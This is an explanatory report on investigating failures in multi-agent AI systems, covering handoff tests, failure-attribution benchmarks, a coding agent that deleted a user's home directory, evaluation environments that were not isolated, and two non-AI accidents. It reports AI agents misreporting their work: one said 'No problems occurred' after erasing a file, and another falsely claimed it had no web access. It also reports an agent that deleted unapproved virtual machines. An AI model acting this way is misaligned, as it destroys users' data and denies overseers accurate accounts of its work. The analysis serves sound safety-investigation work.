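| Scope distortion | A brief turns "prepare the batch" into "pay the batch" |
| Lineage discontinuity | Nobody can trace a payment back to the approval behind it |
| Temporal-validity failure | The payment agent uses an approval that the employee has withdrawn |
| No re-check | The preparation agent accepts "no duplicates" without looking at the search |
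| Detection without consequence | An agent notices that an account number has changed and builds the batch anyway |

No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although some repeated a calculation. If that holds for the payments system, its agents may add up a batch again, but none will check a claim that something is "confirmed" unless the harness makes them.

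Checks of the final results missed many failures. In one scenario, two companies' agents filed the same $24,000 settlement after a service outage and passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the supplier's agent had disclosed the confidential cause of the outage, and a judge gave its conduct 4 out of 10.

Automated agents did much of the tagging, and people checked the most consequential tags. Shekkizhar and colleagues give no rate of agreement between annotators in their description of the method, and they acknowledge that they may have missed failures. They claim to show which failures occur, but not how often.

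### Finding the responsible step

A label does not identify the handoff that needs repair. In automated failure attribution, a model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. Researchers measure the two separately:

agent accuracy = logs with the right agent named ÷ all logs

step accuracy = logs with the right step named ÷ all logs

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, each with a known mistake. The short logs average nine steps and the long ones 29.

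| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

The best models find the step in about half of the short logs and fewer than 40% of the long ones. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 on steps in long logs by a single log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method built for the task and also finds that all the methods it compares are markedly worse at naming the step than at naming the agent.

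Part of the problem may be that models don't express what they have detected. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models. For the largest Qwen model they tested, the classifier identified the right step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14.3%. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may also have picked up patterns in the benchmark, such as where mistakes tend to occur.

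The right answer also depends on the definition. Zheng and colleagues look for the earliest error that ultimately caused the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails:

t* = the smallest t such that all continuations after step t fail

In the story of the unapproved payment, the first definition might point to the lead agent's plan, which had no way to pass the approval rule to the payment agent. The second points to the payment itself, because until then the payment agent could still have asked the employee. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts may reasonably disagree and records each expert's reasons.

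For now, a model's answer is a suggestion about where to look first. The payments team can measure how good the suggestions are on its own logs from the runs with planted lapses, where it already knows which step is at fault.

### When to test again

Clean test runs count only for the version tested. After a component's model, prompt or tools change, the team has to repeat the tests for every handoff that component sends or receives, and restart the count of clean runs at zero.

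In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, replacing the lead agent changed the scores for the final result, while replacing the specialists under the same lead made no consistent difference. Those scores are weak evidence of whether constraints were lost, so a new records agent needs a test too. A small change of wording can also change which agents communicate. Lead agents in these runs tended to contact another agent when the assignment named the documents that agent held, and often ignored agents that were only listed in the directory.

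After the system denied one agent its built-in web tool, the agent reported that it had no web access, although it could have used the command line. A payments agent that loses one search tool might also report that it cannot look for duplicates, and the other agents would probably accept that report.

A provider can also update a hosted model without changing its name, so the team should lock the model version where the provider allows it, and otherwise run a small set of pairs on a regular schedule. The team can add each near miss from daily operation to that set as a new pair.

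## Investigating a failure between components

If a real payment goes out without approval, the company has to find out why, and the agents' own accounts are unreliable evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) mentions an agent that reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. An investigator should therefore rely on records that the agents cannot rewrite, such as the payment tool's log, the ledger and the harness's copy of every message. The procedure has four steps:

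1. Reconstruct the sequence of handoffs.
2. Find the last point at which the assumption was held.
3. Find who could have known that it had lapsed.
4. Replay the run with the assumption restored.

### Tracing an assumption along the chain

For each handoff, the investigator notes the time and the exact text that reached the receiver's context. The list also needs events that involved no agent, such as the engineer's change of ledger. A model can suggest where to look first, but it often names the wrong step. For the unapproved payment in the original system, the list looks like this:

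| Handoff or event | Approval rule | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the finance employee writes to the lead agent | Present | Test |
| Monday: the lead agent briefs the preparation agent | Missing | Test |
| Monday: the preparation agent sends the batch, marked "ready" | Missing | Test |
| Tuesday: the engineer reconnects the payment tool | Missing | Live |
| Tuesday: the payment agent submits the batch | Missing | Live |

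The two assumptions failed in different ways. The approval rule was in the lead agent's context but was lost at the next handoff. The assumption about the ledger became false on Tuesday although the messages stayed the same, so a search for missing text would not find the problem. In other cases, no component ever had the assumption, and the investigator has to go back to the hazard analysis.

In the third step, the investigator asks what information each component had at the time and whether it could have stopped the payment or warned someone. The lead agent had the rule but never saw the finished batch. The engineer knew about the live ledger but not about the batch. The payment tool was connected to the live ledger, but its design didn't require it to report this. The investigator should count only the information each of them had on Tuesday morning, because clues look more obvious after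 a loss.

### Replaying with the assumption restored

A replay starts from the saved state just before the lapse, with dummy tools in place of the real ones. As in the tests before release, some runs repeat the original conditions for comparison, and others restore one assumption and change nothing else. The following results are invented, with 20 runs per version:

| What the investigator restores | Agent submits the batch | Real money would leave |
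|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 19 |
| The approval rule, in the payment agent's record | 1 | 1 |
| The test ledger | 19 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

Restoring either assumption almost always prevents the loss, so neither was the only cause. An investigator who stopped after the second row would repair the rule but leave the ledger problem in place for the next trial run. But if the payment agent had misread "ready" and also found an old approval in the shared folder, correcting only one of these errors might not have prevented the loss, so it is worth restoring the assumptions one at a time and then together.

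Restoring the rule in the payment agent's record tests whether that agent would have obeyed it, while restoring it in the lead agent's brief tests whether the preparation agent would have passed it on. If only the change to the record prevents the payment, the fault lies in the handoff between the preparation agent and the payment agent.

A replay also needs the same model version, which the model's name may not identify. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT received an updated GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August 2026, while the company's coding agent, Codex, kept the July version. After that date, an investigator who used ChatGPT to replay a July failure from Codex would have been testing a different model.

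### The deleted home directory

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He was using Codex in "ultra" mode, which lets the model delegate work to other models (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) describes a cleanup task in which a subagent reportedly worked out the wrong path from `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the process, but much of the folder was already gone.

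OpenAI's explanation came on 16 July from Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. After looking into "a handful of reports", OpenAI had found that such deletions happened most often when three things came together:

- The user had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what a program can reach) and without auto review, a check that rejects high-risk actions.
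- The model tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder.
- It then deleted the real `$HOME` by mistake.

On this account, the agent that ran the command relied on the assumption that the folder to be deleted was temporary, but the path led to the user's own files. Sottiaux did not explain how the mix-up arises. The model may change the setting in one command and delete the folder in another, where the change no longer applies. The missing check was to compare the actual path, just before the deletion, with the folders the agent was allowed to delete.

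Xu and colleagues present the incident as a case of authorization lost in delegation. They write that OpenAI traced it to full access "that the user's request had never authorized". Sottiaux's post does not support this reading, because Sottiaux mentions neither a subagent nor a missing rule. Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode, as Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. He had not authorized the deletion of his files, but an unauthorized action is not evidence that a constraint was lost during delegation. The experiments by Xu and colleagues show only that such losses can happen.

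An investigator would need the lead agent's brief to the subagent to establish that a constraint was lost, but neither Ticong nor the incident database reproduces that brief. The closest case to a handoff failure comes from another user, the developer Joey Kudish, who said that a subagent received a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting files from his home directory in a cleanup he had not requested. That handoff passed on a wrong fact rather than dropping a constraint, and the only evidence for it is Kudish's own account.

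The evidence for excessive permissions is better, since Shumer and OpenAI agree that full access was on. An unverified user post from March, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), describes a similar deletion in full-access mode with the earlier GPT-5.4, which suggests that the risk is not specific to Sol. Permissions explain how the command could reach the files, but not why the agent issued it.

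The remaining factor is the model's conduct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published before these reports, states that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, though still at low absolute rates. Ticong describes an example from OpenAI's internal use in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (simulated computers) and the agent, unable to find them, removed three others without asking. However, that agent chose new targets, while the agent in Sottiaux's explanation misidentified its target. The system card therefore supports the general point about conduct better than it explains this deletion.

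The best-supported explanation is that the model made a mistake about the path and full access turned the mistake into a large loss. A lost constraint is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it. This conclusion depends on OpenAI's investigation of its own product, and OpenAI has an interest in stressing a setting that the user chose. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), Sottiaux promised a detailed post-mortem, more safeguards in the harness and a revised developer message (the standing instructions that Codex gives the model). Revising the message is partly a return to an earlier approach, since OpenAI had used extra cautionary prompts to stop previous models from overwriting users' data, then trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them.

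### Test environments that were not isolated

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real organisations during evaluations because the test environments were misconfigured. The false assumption was that nothing the model did could affect a system outside the test. As with the test ledger, whether that assumption is true depends on the environment, not on how carefully a handoff is worded.

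An outside supplier's involvement divides the assumption among three parties, each with part of the information:

| Party | What it needs to assume | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The environment is closed, so the model may act freely in it | Whether the environment, as the laboratory runs it, can reach the outside |
| Test supplier | The laboratory will run the environment in the way the supplier intended | How the environment was built and which connections it permits |
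| Model | The systems it finds belong to the test | Signs that a system is real, but not the network settings |

If the laboratory treats isolation as the supplier's job and the supplier thinks it depends on how the laboratory runs the test, nobody checks whether the finished setup is isolated. The model can't catch the mistake, because its instructions may describe everything it meets as part of an exercise, and a realistic test is meant to look real.

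The missing check is a test from inside the environment, under the same settings as the evaluation. Before each run, code tries to contact an outside address that the laboratory owns, and the evaluation starts only if the attempt fails. A failed attempt shows only that one route is closed, so the environment also has to block every outgoing connection that nobody has expressly allowed.

To determine who should have noticed a misconfiguration, an investigator still needs the agreement between the laboratory and the supplier, the network settings at the time, and the written description the model was given of its surroundings. These may differ between the three companies, so investigators should not apply a finding about one to the others. A laboratory that reports on its own evaluation is also under investigation, so investigators need the supplier's records to check its account.

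Investigators can replay the failure in two ways. Running the model again in a properly closed environment would show whether isolation would have contained the same actions. Repeating that run, but telling the model plainly that some systems might be real, would show whether it stops when it has reason to doubt the assumption. If it continues anyway, better network settings would hide the model's problem without fixing it.

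### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

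Uber's driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path properly. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. At about 40 miles per hour, the car travels about 18 metres in that second. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow down gradually. Any further action had to come from the operator, who had been looking at her phone.

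Each part depended on another for a safety function:

| Part | What it relied on | Why that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The driving system | The operator would brake or steer in an emergency | She was not watching the road |
| Uber's engineers | The driving system and the operator would replace Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which did not operate in self-driving mode | Neither reacted in time |
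| Uber's managers | A single operator would stay alert and obey the ban on phones | Uber had withdrawn the second operator in 2017 and rarely reviewed the video from inside its cars |
| The state of Arizona | Uber would manage the risks of its own tests | Uber's risk assessment was inadequate, and the state's oversight was insufficient |

The operator was the last safeguard that could still have stopped the car, and Uber could have known that her attention was unreliable. A camera inside the car recorded where she was looking, but Uber did not check the recording against the rule while the car was moving. The board also pointed to automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention to a system that usually works. The operator may therefore have been relying on the driving system even though its safety depended on her attention.

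The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Those factors look more important when investigators ask who relied on whom, because they then see that one person's lapse removed the last protection.

For the investigation, Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched back on and with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own braking system, but that system was already on the road before the crash.

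### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, as it arrived at Mars. The spacecraft used small thruster firings to control its rotation, and each firing also changed its course slightly. Software from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, calculated the effect of the firings and wrote it to a file. Navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the file to work out where the spacecraft was going.

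According to the *Phase I Report* (1999) of NASA's Mishap Investigation Board, the interface specification required the figures in newton-seconds, the metric unit of impulse (force multiplied by time). The contractor's software wrote them in pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so:

true impulse in newton-seconds = 4.45 × number in the file

A firing that the file listed as 10 had delivered an impulse of 44.5 newton-seconds. The navigation software treated the number as 10 newton-seconds and underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. Each firing had little effect, but firings occurred 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The navigators had aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above the surface. The board later estimated the actual height at 57 kilometres, below the minimum of 80 kilometres that the spacecraft could have survived.

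The navigators assumed that the file followed the specification, but the software had departed from the specification from the first file it wrote. The missing check was an end-to-end test that ran a firing of known size through the contractor's software and compared the result with the specification. The board found no sign that anyone had run this test.

The navigators had evidence that something was wrong. Errors in the file format kept them from using the files during the first months of the flight, but within about a week of starting to use them in April 1999, they noticed that the figures seemed to understate the firings. Measurements from Earth could not easily confirm this, because they show movement towards or away from the observer, and most of the push was sideways. The navigators raised their concerns informally instead of through the project's procedure for reporting anomalies,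 so nobody was assigned to resolve them.

The navigators and the spacecraft engineers found the cause six days after the loss, when they compared their figures and saw that the figures differed by a factor of 4.45. The comparison needed no new data, so the two teams could have made it in April.

### What would have helped

The table separates measures that would probably have changed the outcome from those that sound relevant but would probably not have.

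| Case | Would probably have helped | Would probably not have helped | Too little evidence to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home directory | A sandbox, or code that checks the actual path before a deletion | Repeating "clean up only this project" to an agent that takes the folder for a temporary one | Whether the lead agent's brief was faulty, and how often auto review would catch this error |
| Test environments | Blocking outgoing connections by default and testing the block before each run | A supplier's written assurance that nobody tests | Which party should have noticed, and whether a warning would have stopped the models |
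| Uber | Volvo's emergency braking, or an alarm when the operator looks away | Another written ban on phones | Whether a second operator would have seen Herzberg in time |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | An end-to-end test, or a formal inquiry into the odd figures in April | A clearer specification, since the existing one already named the unit | Whether a late course correction could still have saved the spacecraft |

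Better handoff records would have helped the orbiter most. If the file had included a unit next to each number, ordinary code could have rejected or converted any number in the wrong unit. An exact readback would not have caught the error, because both teams would have repeated the same number. A question about what the number meant, such as how much the last firing changed the spacecraft's speed, might have caught it.

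In the deletion and the evaluations, a complete and well-understood record could still have contained the false assumption. An agent that believes it is deleting a temporary folder, or attacking a practice target, can honestly confirm every rule it has received. It helps to check what the folder or target actually is just before the agent acts, and to limit the damage if that check fails. Backups are one way to limit damage. Kudish recovered his files from one, but a backup could not have undone an evaluation's effects on somebody else's systems.

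Asking a person to approve each command is a weaker safeguard than it appears. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that users often can't tell what a command will do, since an ordinary build command may run a script that leaks and corrupts the user's private key. Filters for dangerous commands can also miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete files without using the usual delete command. Restricting access to the files themselves works however the agent tries to reach them.

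There is no good evidence in any of the four cases that a user's rule disappeared in a handoff, which is the failure that most experiments on agents measure. Two of the cases don't involve language models, and four cases are too few to show much about how often any failure occurs. Lost rules may also be harder to detect afterwards, because the proof is in messages that only the company or the user has. NASA and the National Transportation Safety Board could obtain every party's records and publish what they found. For the deleted home directory, the public has screenshots, users' posts and a short explanation from the company that built the agent.
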